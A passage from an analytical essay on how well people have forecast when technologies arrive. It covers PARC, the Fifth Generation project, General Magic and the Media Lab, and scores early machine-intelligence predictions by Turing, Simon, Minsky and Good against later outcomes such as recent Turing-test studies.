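Someone who saw the Star in 1981 could have made a rough forecast from its price. If ordinary buyers would pay $2,000 for a computer, the price had to fall by a factor of 8.25, or about three halvings, which would take four and a half to six years at the Council's rates. The forecast would then be late 1985 to 1987, after the Macintosh but well before such computers were widespread. The method is crude, partly because screens, disks and software fell in price more slowly than chips, but it is more useful than asking how good the Star was.

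Apple also had engineering to do. Invention & Technology's *The Making Of The Mouse* rejects the story that Apple merely took PARC's mouse to market, and compares Apple's improvements to the advance from the Wright brothers' Flyer to the DC-3 airliner.

The mouse took a long time to spread. Engelbart and English built it in 1964, according to TIME's *Forward into the Past*, an essay by someone who worked at PARC. It was first sold commercially 17 years later, with the Star. The Macintosh followed 20 years after the invention, and Windows 95, which the essay credits with making the mouse mainstream, 31 years after. Bill Buxton dates the first mouse to around 1965, which would shorten each lag by about a year. Engelbart earned no royalties because his patent expired before the mouse was widely used.

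### Ten years, more often fifteen

The Council's 1995 report charted such lags for about a dozen innovations. The Council has since updated the chart several times, and people who work on research policy call it the "tire tracks" diagram. The Computing Research Association's *Talking Points for the CSTB Tire Tracks Chart* (2015) explains the lines drawn for each technology. A red line marks the years of university research, and a blue line marks the years of work in industrial laboratories. A dotted black line begins with the first product and turns solid green when the sector reaches a billion dollars. In 1995 the Council concluded that at least 10 years, and more often 15, pass between the first research on a major idea and commercial success.

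Four technologies on the 1995 chart came from the projects described above. The dates in the table come from the Council's written reports, and most run until the technology was in wide use, not until it reached its first billion dollars.

| Technology | Early research | Commercial success | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-sharing | CTSS runs, 1961 | Almost every mainframe has it, mid-1970s | About 14 |
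| Workstations | Alto, 1973 | Sun Microsystems, founded in 1982, passes $4 billion a year by 1994 | 9–21 |
| Networking | ARPANET, 1970 | Internet comes of age, early 1990s | About 20 |
| Graphical interfaces | Engelbart's laboratory, 1960s | Commonplace on personal computers, 1990s | About 30 |

Only time-sharing fits comfortably within the Council's 10 to 15 years. The different endpoints explain some of the gap, since an industry can reach a billion dollars long before most people use its products. Relying on the rule is risky. A forecaster who applied it to the mouse in 1964 would have expected commercial success between 1974 and 1979, before anyone had sold one.

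The chart also has survivorship bias, because the Council started from industries that existed and worked back to the research behind them. The 1995 cut-off shortens the measured lags too, because an idea from 1980 could appear on the chart only if it succeeded within 15 years.

### The view from 1963 and 1972

In 1963 an outsider could have read Licklider's essay, learned that he now had a budget, and visited MIT to watch people use CTSS. Hardware was also getting cheaper. All of this was good evidence that interactive computing would work.

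The same kind of evidence also favoured machine intelligence. That year John McCarthy founded an AI project at Stanford with the goal, according to a later account that Muehlhauser quotes, of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. McCarthy was as talented as anyone at Project MAC, and the falling price of hardware would help him just as much. There were also demonstrations, such as a program Licklider mentions that proved plane geometry theorems about as fast as Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes. An outsider who counted talent, money and demonstrations would probably have backed both time-sharing and the ten-year plan for a thinking machine.

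People at MIT used CTSS for their own work, but probably nobody relied on the geometry program to prove a theorem they needed. Outsiders could have seen this difference at the time, without knowing how either system worked, by asking who would complain if each were switched off. Licklider had noticed something similar in 1960, when he wrote that programs able to work out their own methods had so far achieved only "demonstration in principle."

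By 1972 observers had more evidence. Engelbart had shown NLS in public, the ARPANET was growing, a market for time-sharing existed, and Intel had delivered the first microprocessor the year before. Anyone who followed the field closely could have noticed where Taylor's recruits were going. In The Technium's *Scenius, or Communal Genius*, Kevin Kelly lists PARC among the places where a whole group becomes unusually creative, and thinks that most such places look ordinary from outside. PARC probably looked ordinary to a passer-by, but its staff list would have impressed anyone who had been to ARPA's annual meetings for its researchers.

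The timing was much less clear. In 1972, commercial computers were still expensive tools for large organisations. After eight years, the mouse had spread to a research group in Canada and hardly anywhere else, so a sceptic could fairly have called it a failure. Someone who judged PARC's researchers correctly in 1972 would still have waited 12 years for the Macintosh.

### A history by its participants

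Many of the people who tell this story took part in it. Lazowska (2012) calls the 1995 study the "Brooks-Sutherland" report, after Fred Brooks, who had managed OS/360, and Ivan Sutherland, who had run ARPA's computing office. Much of what the Council reports about how that office worked comes from a 1989 interview with Taylor. Supporters of research funding also showed the charts to Congress.

This probably affects who gets the credit more than it affects the dates. The Council's 1999 history, for example, traces the idea for the spreadsheet to two students who had worked on Project MAC, although VisiCalc began in a Harvard classroom.

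It may also make failures harder to see, and some of ARPA's computing projects were disappointing. In 1965 Project MAC began work on Multics, a more ambitious time-sharing system, with General Electric and Bell Laboratories. Bell withdrew in 1969 because a commercial product was still many years away, though the system was finished that year and eventually supported 1,000 terminals at MIT. Speech recognition made so little early progress that the government cut its funding for a time. The government also gave up on machine translation, though ARPA was only one of several possible sponsors of that work. The ten years McCarthy had allowed for building a fully intelligent machine ended in 1973 without one.

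The National Research Council acknowledges these cases but judges them generously. Some of Bell's researchers, frustrated by the complexity of Multics, later wrote a much simpler operating system, Unix, which the Council counts as a lasting spin-off of Project MAC. The Council also argues that projects people see as failures often teach valuable lessons. That is a fair defence of public research, but by that standard almost any project eventually counts as a success. For example, the Council's 2012 report lists antilock brakes among the results of AI research, though it says the field's original goal was to simulate human-level intelligence.

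## The Fifth Generation project, General Magic and the MIT Media Lab: similar promise, missed timing

PARC's staff would have impressed a well-informed visitor in 1972, but that helps a forecaster only if the staff of disappointing projects looked less impressive. To find out, we have to look for talent, money, confidence and other signs of promise in projects that fell short.

Japan's Fifth Generation project, the American company General Magic and the MIT Media Lab all showed similar signs of promise in the 1980s and early 1990s. Each had a fairly good idea of what computers would eventually do but was wrong or vague about when.

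### The Fifth Generation

In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge, translate, and talk with people in ordinary language. A new institute in Tokyo, ICOT, opened the next year with researchers on loan from the big electronics companies. The government spent about 54 billion yen (roughly $400 million) on the project.

The timing looked right because *expert systems*, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, were starting to make money. According to figures that Muehlhauser quotes from a standard textbook, one that configured orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and 500 in development.

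The project bet on *logic programming*. In most languages, a programmer lists the steps the computer must take. In a logic program, the programmer states facts and rules, and the computer searches for a proof. Given the facts that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Carol's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, it can work out that Ann is Carol's grandparent. Thousands of rules create many possible lines of proof, so ICOT planned machines with hundreds of processors to explore them in parallel. Its target was at least 100 million logical inferences per second, about a thousand times what 1981 machines could manage.

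By 1992 ICOT had working prototypes and had roughly met the lower end of that target. Few outsiders wanted the machines. Ordinary workstations had become much faster, and they ran logic programs well enough as well as other software. Faster inference also had not produced a computer that could hold a conversation.

The project's score therefore depends on which marker is used. If the promise was a parallel inference machine by 1991, the machine took about 11 years instead of 10, a ratio of 1.1. If the promise was a computer that could converse fluently with the public, that arrived in about 2022, a ratio of 4.1. The systems that did it learned from enormous amounts of text instead of relying on hand-written rules.

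American computer companies responded to the Japanese plan by forming a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. ARPA, by then called DARPA, began its own programme, Strategic Computing, which spent about $1 billion over a decade. Because the American spending was partly a reaction to the Japanese forecast, it was not independent evidence that the technology was ready.

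### General Magic

General Magic began as a project at Apple in 1989 and became a separate company the next year. Its founders included Andy Hertzfeld and Bill Atkinson, who had written much of the Macintosh's software, and its partners included Sony, Motorola and AT&T. The founders wanted to put a small communicating computer in everybody's pocket.

The first product to use General Magic's software, Sony's Magic Link, went on sale in 1994 for about $800. It had a touchscreen, a calendar, an address book and email, but it was too big for most pockets and its built-in modem needed a telephone line. It sold very badly. The company closed in 2002, five years before Apple released the iPhone.

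General Magic's device had expensive components and a slow connection. The company expected people to send messages and buy things over a private AT&T network, just as the public was discovering the World Wide Web. It also never settled who needed the device enough to pay for it. It is hard to say which of these problems mattered most, but better engineering at General Magic could not have lowered the price of components or built a fast mobile network.

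The iPhone came out in 2007, 13 years after the Magic Link. At the National Research Council's doubling rate, the same money would have bought about 90 to 400 times as much computing by then.

General Magic hired talented people. Tony Fadell, who worked there as a young engineer, later led the development of the iPod and helped develop the iPhone, and his colleague Andy Rubin co-founded Android. An investor who predicted that these people would help create the smartphone would have been right but would still have lost money on General Magic's shares.

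### The Media Lab and Branwen's argument

The Media Lab opened in 1985 under Nicholas Negroponte, who expected broadcasting, publishing and computing to merge. The writer Stewart Brand spent time there and described its projects in a 1988 book, *The Media Lab*. One project assembled a personal newspaper for each reader from electronic news services.

Gwern Branwen reread Brand's book about three decades later for an essay, *Timing Technology*. Much of the book read like a description of ordinary life in the 1990s and 2000s, with broadband connections and pocket computers, but hardly anyone in it had become rich from these technologies. They were usually a few years too early or too late, and people Brand never mentions made the money.

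Branwen concludes that people can often foresee that a technology is possible and desirable, but not exactly when it will succeed. The timing depends on bottlenecks such as component prices, and a product may have several at once. Because many people have the same good ideas, founders who wait until the moment is obviously right will find that a competitor has already taken the market, so some always start too soon. After one founder happens to start at the right time, people forget the others and the success looks inevitable.

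Virtual reality is the essay's clearest case of missed timing. People had the idea in the 1950s, more than half a century before screens and processors were good enough. Jaron Lanier, who sold early headsets, blames his generation's failures on the cost of sensors, displays and batteries. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the headset maker Oculus, read the researchers' papers and found them poor guides to timing, because few people want to publish a study concluding that their own field should pause for twenty years.

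Videophones show how people can give up on an idea for the wrong reason. Visitors saw one at the New York World's Fair in 1964, and after it failed to catch on, people explained that nobody wanted to put on makeup before answering a call. The old videophones probably weren't good enough, since by 2012 Branwen's aunt was using her iPhone to see her daughter half a continent away.

Even certainty that a technology will succeed might not make anyone rich. There were 272 American car companies in 1909, and most of their shareholders would have done badly despite being right about cars. Branwen thinks society can still use the knowledge by spreading its attempts according to *Thompson sampling*, a statistical method that chooses each option with a probability equal to its current chance of being the best. If virtual reality has, say, a 5% chance of being the best opportunity available, about 5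 of every 100 entrepreneurs should try it. If they all fail and the chance drops to 1%, one of the next hundred should still try, in case the bottleneck has gone.

The claim about foresight has weaker evidence than the claim about timing. Branwen did not score every prediction in Brand's book, so we don't know how many never came true, and a reader who owns a smartphone will notice the passages that describe something like one. A prediction without a date also can't be proved wrong, because it could still come true later. Calling a technology "foreseeable" may mean little more than that one of many enthusiasts predicted it.

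### When people got the timing right

Some forecasters judged the timing well, as Licklider did with computer networks and Ben Rosen did with VisiCalc. In 1996, two years after the Magic Link, Palm introduced the Pilot, a pocket organiser that cost $299 and sold more than a million units in about 18 months.

Licklider, Rosen and Palm each had an advantage that General Magic lacked. Licklider soon controlled money for building his network, and Rosen had used a finished program. Palm left out most of what made the Magic Link hard to build and let customers connect the Pilot to a computer they already owned. In effect, Palm had to predict only what would sell with the parts available in 1996, which is much easier than predicting when the whole vision will arrive.

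A measured trend can also narrow the range. Branwen thinks Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, can indicate timing to within a decade or so. It can't be much more precise because forecasters may misjudge how much computing a product needs. If computing per dollar doubles every 18 to 24 months, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings, would move the date by 5 to 6.6 years. An error of a factor of 100 would move it by 10 to 13 years.

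According to Luckey, building the headset he eventually sold would have cost a few thousand dollars in the second half of 2007 and about $500 by the middle of 2008. That is at least a fourfold fall in roughly a year, far faster than Moore's law, so a forecaster who followed only chips would have expected the headset too late. Luckey also says that nobody was paying attention. He did not found Oculus until 2012, so if his figures are right, an affordable headset was possible for about four years before anyone pursued it. This is evidence against Branwen's view that entrepreneurs are constantly trying every attractive idea.

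So Branwen is right that nobody should expect to predict, long in advance, the year a technology will arrive. People have forecast better when they were looking only a short time ahead, could influence the result, or had reduced the question to the price of one component.

### Scenes

In 1996 the musician Brian Eno proposed the word *scenius* for the intelligence of a whole cultural scene, as opposed to individual genius. If such scenes produce breakthroughs, a forecaster might look for promising groups and worry less about what they are building. Kevin Kelly, who put PARC on his list of such places, thinks that members of a scene admire one another's risks, share tools quickly and treat each success as everyone's, and that their neighbours tolerate their oddities. He doubts that anyone can create such a scene on purpose. The newsletter of the investment company OSV surveys the main writing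 on scenius.

General Magic probably had all four of Kelly's features. The writer Packy McCormick has since expanded the list to eleven, adding features such as competition, a regular meeting place and a recent catastrophe. As the list grows, it becomes easier to find most of the features in almost any lively group. In 2021 McCormick predicted that the Covid pandemic would be history's greatest catalyst for progress and creativity, a prediction readers can check.

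The physicist Michael Nielsen has raised better doubts, which OSV also reports. He contrasts Renaissance Florence, which seems to have turned people into great artists, with wartime Los Alamos, which collected physicists who were already great. PARC looks more like Los Alamos, since Robert Taylor recruited people whose work he had funded. Nielsen also suspects that some supposed causes of a great scene are consequences of arriving early in a field with much left to discover. He would judge a scene by whether it opened up many new possibilities, a sensible test that nobody can apply until afterwards.

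In *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2018) reports that in Western, Islamic, Chinese and Japanese history, generations with many eminent creators tended to follow generations that also had many. The most eminent scientists and artists also had more ties to other eminent people. These studies show that golden ages existed, but they rely on later judgements of who was eminent, so they don't tell us whether people at the time could have recognised one.

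### Simultaneous invention

Some people think it hardly matters which individuals work on a technology. In 1917 the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber pointed out that separate people often make the same discovery at about the same time. Gregor Mendel found the laws of heredity in 1865, but his work had little effect, and three botanists rediscovered the laws within a few weeks of each other in 1900. Kroeber concluded that heredity "infallibly must have been discovered then." If he was right, a forecaster could ignore who worked on a project and ask only whether the preconditions were in place.

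Simonton objects that many supposedly independent discoveries were not independent. An English optician, for example, patented a lens free of colour distortion in 1758 after hearing that somebody else had secretly made one. He also argues that many were not the same discovery. Newton's calculus, for example, differed greatly from Leibniz's. Finally, over a third of these discoveries were not repeated for a decade or more, and Mendel's was not repeated for 35 years, which is odd if the state of knowledge at the time made them inevitable.

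His remaining objection is statistical. Discoveries made only once outnumber all those made more than once, and pairs outnumber triplets and larger groups combined. This closely fits the *Poisson distribution*, which describes how often independent, unlikely events occur. If a discovery has λ discoverers on average in some period, the probability that it has exactly *k* is

e<sup>−λ</sup>λ<sup>*k*</sup> / *k*!

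Suppose discoveries had an average of one discoverer each per decade. In a given decade, about 37% would have no discoverer, 37% would have one, 18% two and 8% three or more. If the average were five, fewer than 1% would have none and 88% would have three or more. The historical pattern looks much more like the first case, so an idea can be ready to be discovered and still go undiscovered for a decade.

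Simonton goes too far when he declares Kroeber's determinism dead. As he says, publishing a discovery stops others from making it again. The average gap between duplicates fell from about 86 years in the sixteenth century to about two in the twentieth, as news travelled faster. Some discoveries made only once would therefore have been made again if the first discoverer had not published. His figures are good evidence against the idea that a discovery has a fixed date, but they do not show that it would never have been made without its discoverer.

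The stored-program computers of 1948 to 1950 fail Simonton's test of independence because their builders shared ideas, but they show how quickly several groups can succeed once a bottleneck is removed. By contrast, many companies tried to make virtual reality headsets and pocket computers in the 1990s, which showed that the ideas were attractive but not that the timing was right.

### "Fifty years" before the aeroplane

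All of this assumes that a breakthrough gives some warning, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, doubts that it does. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he claimed that key technologies often still seem decades away five years before they appear, even to the scientists closest to them. He gave two main examples. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, but they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but he ran one in 1942.

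Wright did say this, but much later. *Great Aviation Quotes* traces the remark to a speech in Paris on 5 November 1908, where he accepted a medal and joked modestly about his failure as a prophet. The blog post *It was encouraging to learn that the work of predecessors could not be relied upon* has a different version from Fred C. Kelly, the brothers' biographer. In that version, Wright was on his way home from the 1901 glider trials when he doubted that man would fly in a thousand years. He probably said something gloomy that summer, but the number is unreliable.

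The 1901 forecast was also not Wilbur's settled opinion. In May 1900 he had written to the engineer Octave Chanute that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible to man," according to Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright (7 quotes)*. Taken literally, the forecast scores 0.04, one of the worst in this history, but it sounds more like momentary discouragement than an estimate. The brothers had learned from the trials that they could not rely on their predecessors' work. Orville later said that this was encouraging in a way, because it meant that people needed more knowledge, not that flight was impossible.

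The figure for Fermi seems to come from the physicist Leo Szilard, who recalled that Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when asked what that meant, said 10%. Giving something a 10% chance is quite different from saying it is decades away, and things with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Yudkowsky adds that Fermi said in 1940 that useful nuclear power was fifty years off, if it was possible at all, but he admits he did not keep the citation, so this claim should count for little.

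Even with perfect sources, two surprising successes could not show how often insiders are surprised. Many insiders in this history erred in the other direction. Babbage, Backus and the company that promised Lyons its equipment all knew their projects intimately, yet thought they were much closer to finishing than they were.

Yudkowsky's more general point still holds. "I don't see how to do it" feels the same whether the answer is two years away or fifty. A comment on his essay illustrates this with a 20-sided die. Somebody waiting for a 1 should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before it comes up. If an invention has a 5% chance of arriving each year, a sensible forecaster will always say "about twenty years," including the year before it arrives, but should also give it a 23% chance of arriving within five years.

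The die is a good model of the wait for a missing idea but a poor one of the wait for a price to fall. Nobody in 1901 could predict when someone would have the necessary insight about wings, but someone in 1970 could have watched the cost of memory fall towards what a household could afford.

### Grace's reply

Yudkowsky also argues that there will be no "fire alarm" for human-level AI, meaning an event that makes it socially acceptable for everybody to act. He relies on a 1968 experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Three-quarters of those who were alone reported it, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who looked unconcerned.

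Katja Grace (2021), who studies AI forecasting, replies that hardly any danger has an alarm of this kind, and that even fire doesn't. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, the people sitting with actors stayed where they were even though an alarm was also ringing. Worry about the ozone layer and about genetic engineering spread gradually from a few scientists to many. She expects the evidence about AI to keep changing gradually too, and recommends deciding in advance on measurable benchmarks and on what to do when AI reaches them. A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms*, the copy of her essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the rarity of alarms is compatible with Yudkowsky's argument and may be the problem.

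Grace does not discuss Wright or Fermi, and the aeroplane fits her account less well because most of the evidence stayed out of sight. By October 1905 the Wrights had a machine that could turn, circle and stay up for half an hour, yet the press and public did not know of them, according to American Heritage. They then stopped flying until 1908, when crowds in France saw Wilbur in the air. Smithsonian Magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and His Great White Bird* quotes Orville's remark that hardly anyone believed in flight before seeing it. For nearly five years, a sensible outsider could have debated when flight would arrive, although it already had. Grace's account of evidence building up gradually better describes work done in public, such as time-sharing.

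### How much a sign is worth

The Wrights also lacked the usual signs of promise. They had no research group, and *They Wouldn't Believe* puts their total expenses at less than $2,000. They had some help, especially from Chanute, and Wilbur later gave him great credit.

| Project | Famous talent | Ample money | Main obstacle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xerox Alto | Yes | Yes | Price of hardware | Macintosh, 11 years later |
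| Fifth Generation | Yes | Yes | Nobody knew how to program understanding | No conversing computer in ten years |
| General Magic | Yes | Yes | Components and networks | Closed in 2002 |
| Wright brothers | No | No | Unreliable data on wings | Flew in 1903 |

An observer would learn little from a project's talent and money if both were also common among failures. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of ambitious projects succeed on time, and that 80% of the successes and 60% of the failures gather famous talent. Of 1,000 projects, 80 of the 100 successes and 540 of the 900 failures would have such talent. Since only 80 of those 620 projects would succeed, seeing the talent would raise the estimated chance of success from 10% to about 13%.

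Someone who studied only the 100 successes would have found famous talent in four out of five and thought it an excellent sign. Raising the chance of success above 50% would take eight independent signs of this strength. Real signs are rarely independent, because famous people attract money, which then attracts more famous people.

A sign that appeared in 60% of successes but only 10% of failures would be far more useful. It would raise the same 10% chance to 40%, although it would miss two successes in five. The cases suggest a few candidates, such as whether people outside the project already depend on it for their own work, as they did on time-sharing. This sign can be misread. Companies depended on expert systems in the 1980s, but those were narrow programs on existing computers, so their use was little evidence of whether ICOT's machines would ever hold a conversation.

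It also seems to matter whether a project's team can identify its main obstacle, and whether that obstacle is shrinking or is one the team can remove. Xerox could pay extra for hardware whose price was falling. The Wrights could test wings themselves. General Magic had to wait for other companies to build the networks it needed, and ICOT did not know what was missing. Special-purpose hardware is a warning sign if ordinary computers are likely to catch up before it is ready. Another is an estimate of the time remaining that doesn't shrink as the months pass, as happened with FORTRAN.

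These candidate signs come from a few projects whose endings are well known, and hindsight bias does the most damage in such cases. A fair test, as Grace advises, would start now, with a list of current projects, a written judgement on each sign, and a date for checking the results.

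## Early forecasts of machine intelligence, 1950–1973, and how they turned out

Between 1950 and 1973, several prominent people in computing put dates on the arrival of machine intelligence, and most of those dates have passed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) says that AI forecasters have too few settled forecasts to calibrate against, which makes these early ones useful. The famous quotations often leave out some of what the forecasters wrote, and the omissions sometimes affect how a forecast should be scored.

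### Turing's five minutes

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing proposed an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then says which is which. He believed that in about fifty years, computers with a memory of about 10<sup>9</sup> binary digits would play it well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that these figures were part of his forecast for about 2000, not his criterion for passing the test.

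Turing's forecast sets a fairly low bar, since a machine meets it if interrogators mistake it for the human in 30% of games. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had students and paid online participants question a person and a program at the same time for five minutes. When GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, was told to play an introverted 19-year-old who liked internet culture, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time. Without that persona, they picked it 36% of the time, still enough to meet the forecast. Interrogators also picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, so the threshold partly measures how easily people are misled.

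If the forecast came true in 2025, it took 75 years instead of 50, or 1.5 times as long as predicted. Counting from an easier version of the game, played in 2023, would barely change that ratio. In that version, more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a program, and those chatting with a program identified it only 60% of the time.

Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, considers claims of a pass premature. When that experiment removed the time limit, only one participant mistook GPT-4 for the human. This is a good objection to the claim that GPT-4 passed the test, but Turing's forecast specified five minutes. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, also set no time limit, and they tested a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, in Finnish. Their games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, and judges correctly identified the human in 17 of 36.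 The model wrote its own role instructions, so the result can't be attributed to a researcher's clever prompt. Thirty-six games are too few to distinguish guessing from two-thirds accuracy, but even two-thirds would fall within the 70% limit in Turing's forecast.

Machines do much worse at passing as human in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged the best English-speaking system to be human 38% of the time, compared with 87% for real people. Turing deliberately kept voices out of his game, so this result doesn't affect the score for his forecast.

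Turing made a second forecast that is quoted much less often. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he said on the BBC in 1952 that it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. The Finnish judges could ask whatever they liked. If their game counts, the event took 74 years, and the ratio of actual to forecast time is at most 0.74. However, Newman, who raised the question, might have wanted tougher judges than volunteers offered a chance to win a gift card. Turing may therefore have been too pessimistic about this harder test, even though his first forecast, for an easier test, was too optimistic.

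Turing's reasoning about memory was half right. A billion binary digits is 125 megabytes, about 6,000 times what the Manchester computer had in 1950, and ordinary desktop computers had roughly that much by 2000. The hardware arrived on schedule, but nobody knew how to write a program that could use it to play the game. LLaMa-3.1-405B, the other model that did well in Jones and Bergen's experiment, contains 405 billion adjustable numbers, which even at one binary digit each would need 405 times the memory Turing had in mind.

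Turing also thought that machines probably didn't need to get any faster. A model like Llama uses each of its parameters at least once for every word it produces. At EDSAC's speed of 1.4 milliseconds per addition, producing one word would take at least about 18 years.

Turing saw that writing the program would be the main difficulty. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that rate for fifty years could write about a billion, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket." He wanted a quicker method and suggested building a machine with a mind like a child's and then teaching it. He expected that its teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. This description fits today's language models, which learn from text, better than the hand-written programs that dominated the field for decades after his death.

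### Ten years for chess, theorems, music and psychology

Herbert Simon read the next set of forecasts to a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He had written the talk with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They believed that computers could now begin to solve ill-structured problems, which have no known recipe for a solution, such as drafting a policy on sick leave. Their best evidence was the Logic Theorist, a program that found proofs of theorems in logic. *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020) reproduces their four predictions for the next ten years.

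In a 1957 speech, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell forecast that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, after 40 years, or four times as long as forecast. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a chess player who says he laughed at the forecast at the time, because he had read about the chess program behind it and knew too much about chess. He told the story afterwards and misdated the speech to 1956, so it is weak evidence of what he thought then.

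They also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open for about sixty years. Counting that proof gives a ratio of 3.9, but a person had proposed the conjecture, so the program proved the theorem without discovering it. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method from 1969 needs. Counting that result instead raises the ratio to 6.8. The importance of both results is debatable, but waiting for a more important one in 2026 would raise the ratio only to 6.9.

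The third prediction was that critics would accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value. It is too vague about which critics, and how many, to be scored. Simon told the banquet audience that a competent judge already found the music of the ILLIAC computer in Illinois interesting, so he may have thought this prediction was nearly fulfilled.

The fourth forecast was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them. This hasn't happened, even counting the qualitative statements, so the ratio is at least 6.9.

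Simon also announced that there were already "machines that think, that learn and that create," and that in a "visible future" they would handle every kind of problem people do. The mathematician Richard Bellman replied in 1958 that it was irresponsible to describe machines in such words without carefully defining the terms. He was right, at least for the purpose of checking forecasts, which requires clear terms. The chess forecast is easy to check because everyone knows what a champion is.

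### "Any work that a man can do"

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." Muehlhauser, who tracked down many of the original texts, found that the rest of the passage is about comparative advantage. Simon expected people to keep jobs that required adapting to rough surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, as well as some problem solving and face-to-face service.

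Comparative advantage depends on what each worker gives up to do a task. Suppose a machine can process 100 invoices or serve 10 customers in an hour, and a person can process 5 invoices or serve 4 customers. The machine is better at both, but it processes 10 fewer invoices for each customer it serves, while the person gives up only 1.25. If there aren't enough machines to do everything, the person should serve the customers.

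Muehlhauser takes the passage as a reason to doubt that Simon was forecasting anything like human-level AI. The context does soften Simon's prediction about employment, because people can have a comparative advantage even when machines are better at every job. But it doesn't weaken his technical claim. No machine can yet do every job a person can, so the ratio is at least 3.3.

Marvin Minsky, who helped organise the field's founding conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, was more cautious at first. In 1961 he said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime." He died in 2016 without seeing this happen, but the forecast can't be scored because he said only that it "may" happen. In 1967 he was convinced that within a generation few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially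 solved."

If a generation is 25 to 30 years, he meant 1992 to 1997. Few people would say that the problem was substantially solved by then. If the models of the mid-2020s solved it, it took about twice as long as he forecast, and if it is still unsolved, his error is larger.

| Forecast | Expected | Happened | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, five-minute game, 1950 | 2000 | 2025 | 1.5 |
| Turing, no questions barred, 1952 | 2052 or later | 2026, if the Finnish game counts | At most 0.74 |
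| Simon and Newell, chess, 1957 | 1967 | 1997 | 4 |
| Simon and Newell, theorem, 1957 | 1967 | 1996 or 2025 | 3.9–6.8 |
| Simon and Newell, music, 1957 | 1967 | No agreed test | None |
| Simon and Newell, psychology, 1957 | 1967 | Not yet | At least 6.9 |
| Simon, any work, 1960 | 1980 | Not yet | At least 3.3 |
| Minsky, AI substantially solved, 1967 | 1992–1997 | Mid-2020s at the earliest | At least about 2 |

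Turing looks much better than the others, partly because dividing by a longer forecast gives a smaller ratio. If an event takes 70 years, the ratio of actual to predicted time is 7 for a forecast of ten years and 1.4 for a forecast of fifty. We can conclude from these ratios that ten years was far too short, but not that Turing understood the problem five times as well as the others.

### Good's moving date

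I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, forecast the same kind of event several times, so we can see how his estimate changed. He expected that once a machine was good enough at designing machines, it would design better ones, and progress would become explosive. Muehlhauser quotes the forecasts.

| Year | What Good forecast | Date implied | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1979 | 20 |
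| 1962 | An explosion in science, led by machines | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not this century | 2000 at the latest | Up to 35 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994 | 24 |

Good's estimate of the time remaining fell between 1959 and 1962, as it should have, but then rose. In 1970 he gave 24 years, when his 1959 date would have left nine. His wording had also changed from a useful artificial brain to an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, and which may be harder to build. But in 1959 he already expected the brain to set off an intelligence explosion, so he probably had much the same event in mind. The 1962 forecast now has a ratio of at least 4, and the 1970 forecast at least 2.3.

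In 1962 Good argued that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, and one with that of a baby Newton only slightly more than that. He guessed that the total cost would be between $50 million and $5 billion. All the later steps depended on the lizard-level machine, and he had no evidence about how long it would take to build.

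Revising a date is not a mistake in itself, as the example of the 20-sided die shows. But Good's ranges were narrow, whereas the date in the die example is very uncertain. In 1959 he gave 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2," which is about 13 to 30 years. If the chance of arrival had been 5% each year, as with the die, that range would have had only about a 29% chance of including the arrival date. By 1970 he had moved his central date from 1979 to 1994, which was outside his original range, and this was a useful warning that he knew less than he thought.

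### What his colleagues expected

Turing, Simon, Minsky and Good were famous, and nobody has shown that they were typical. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later than that. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

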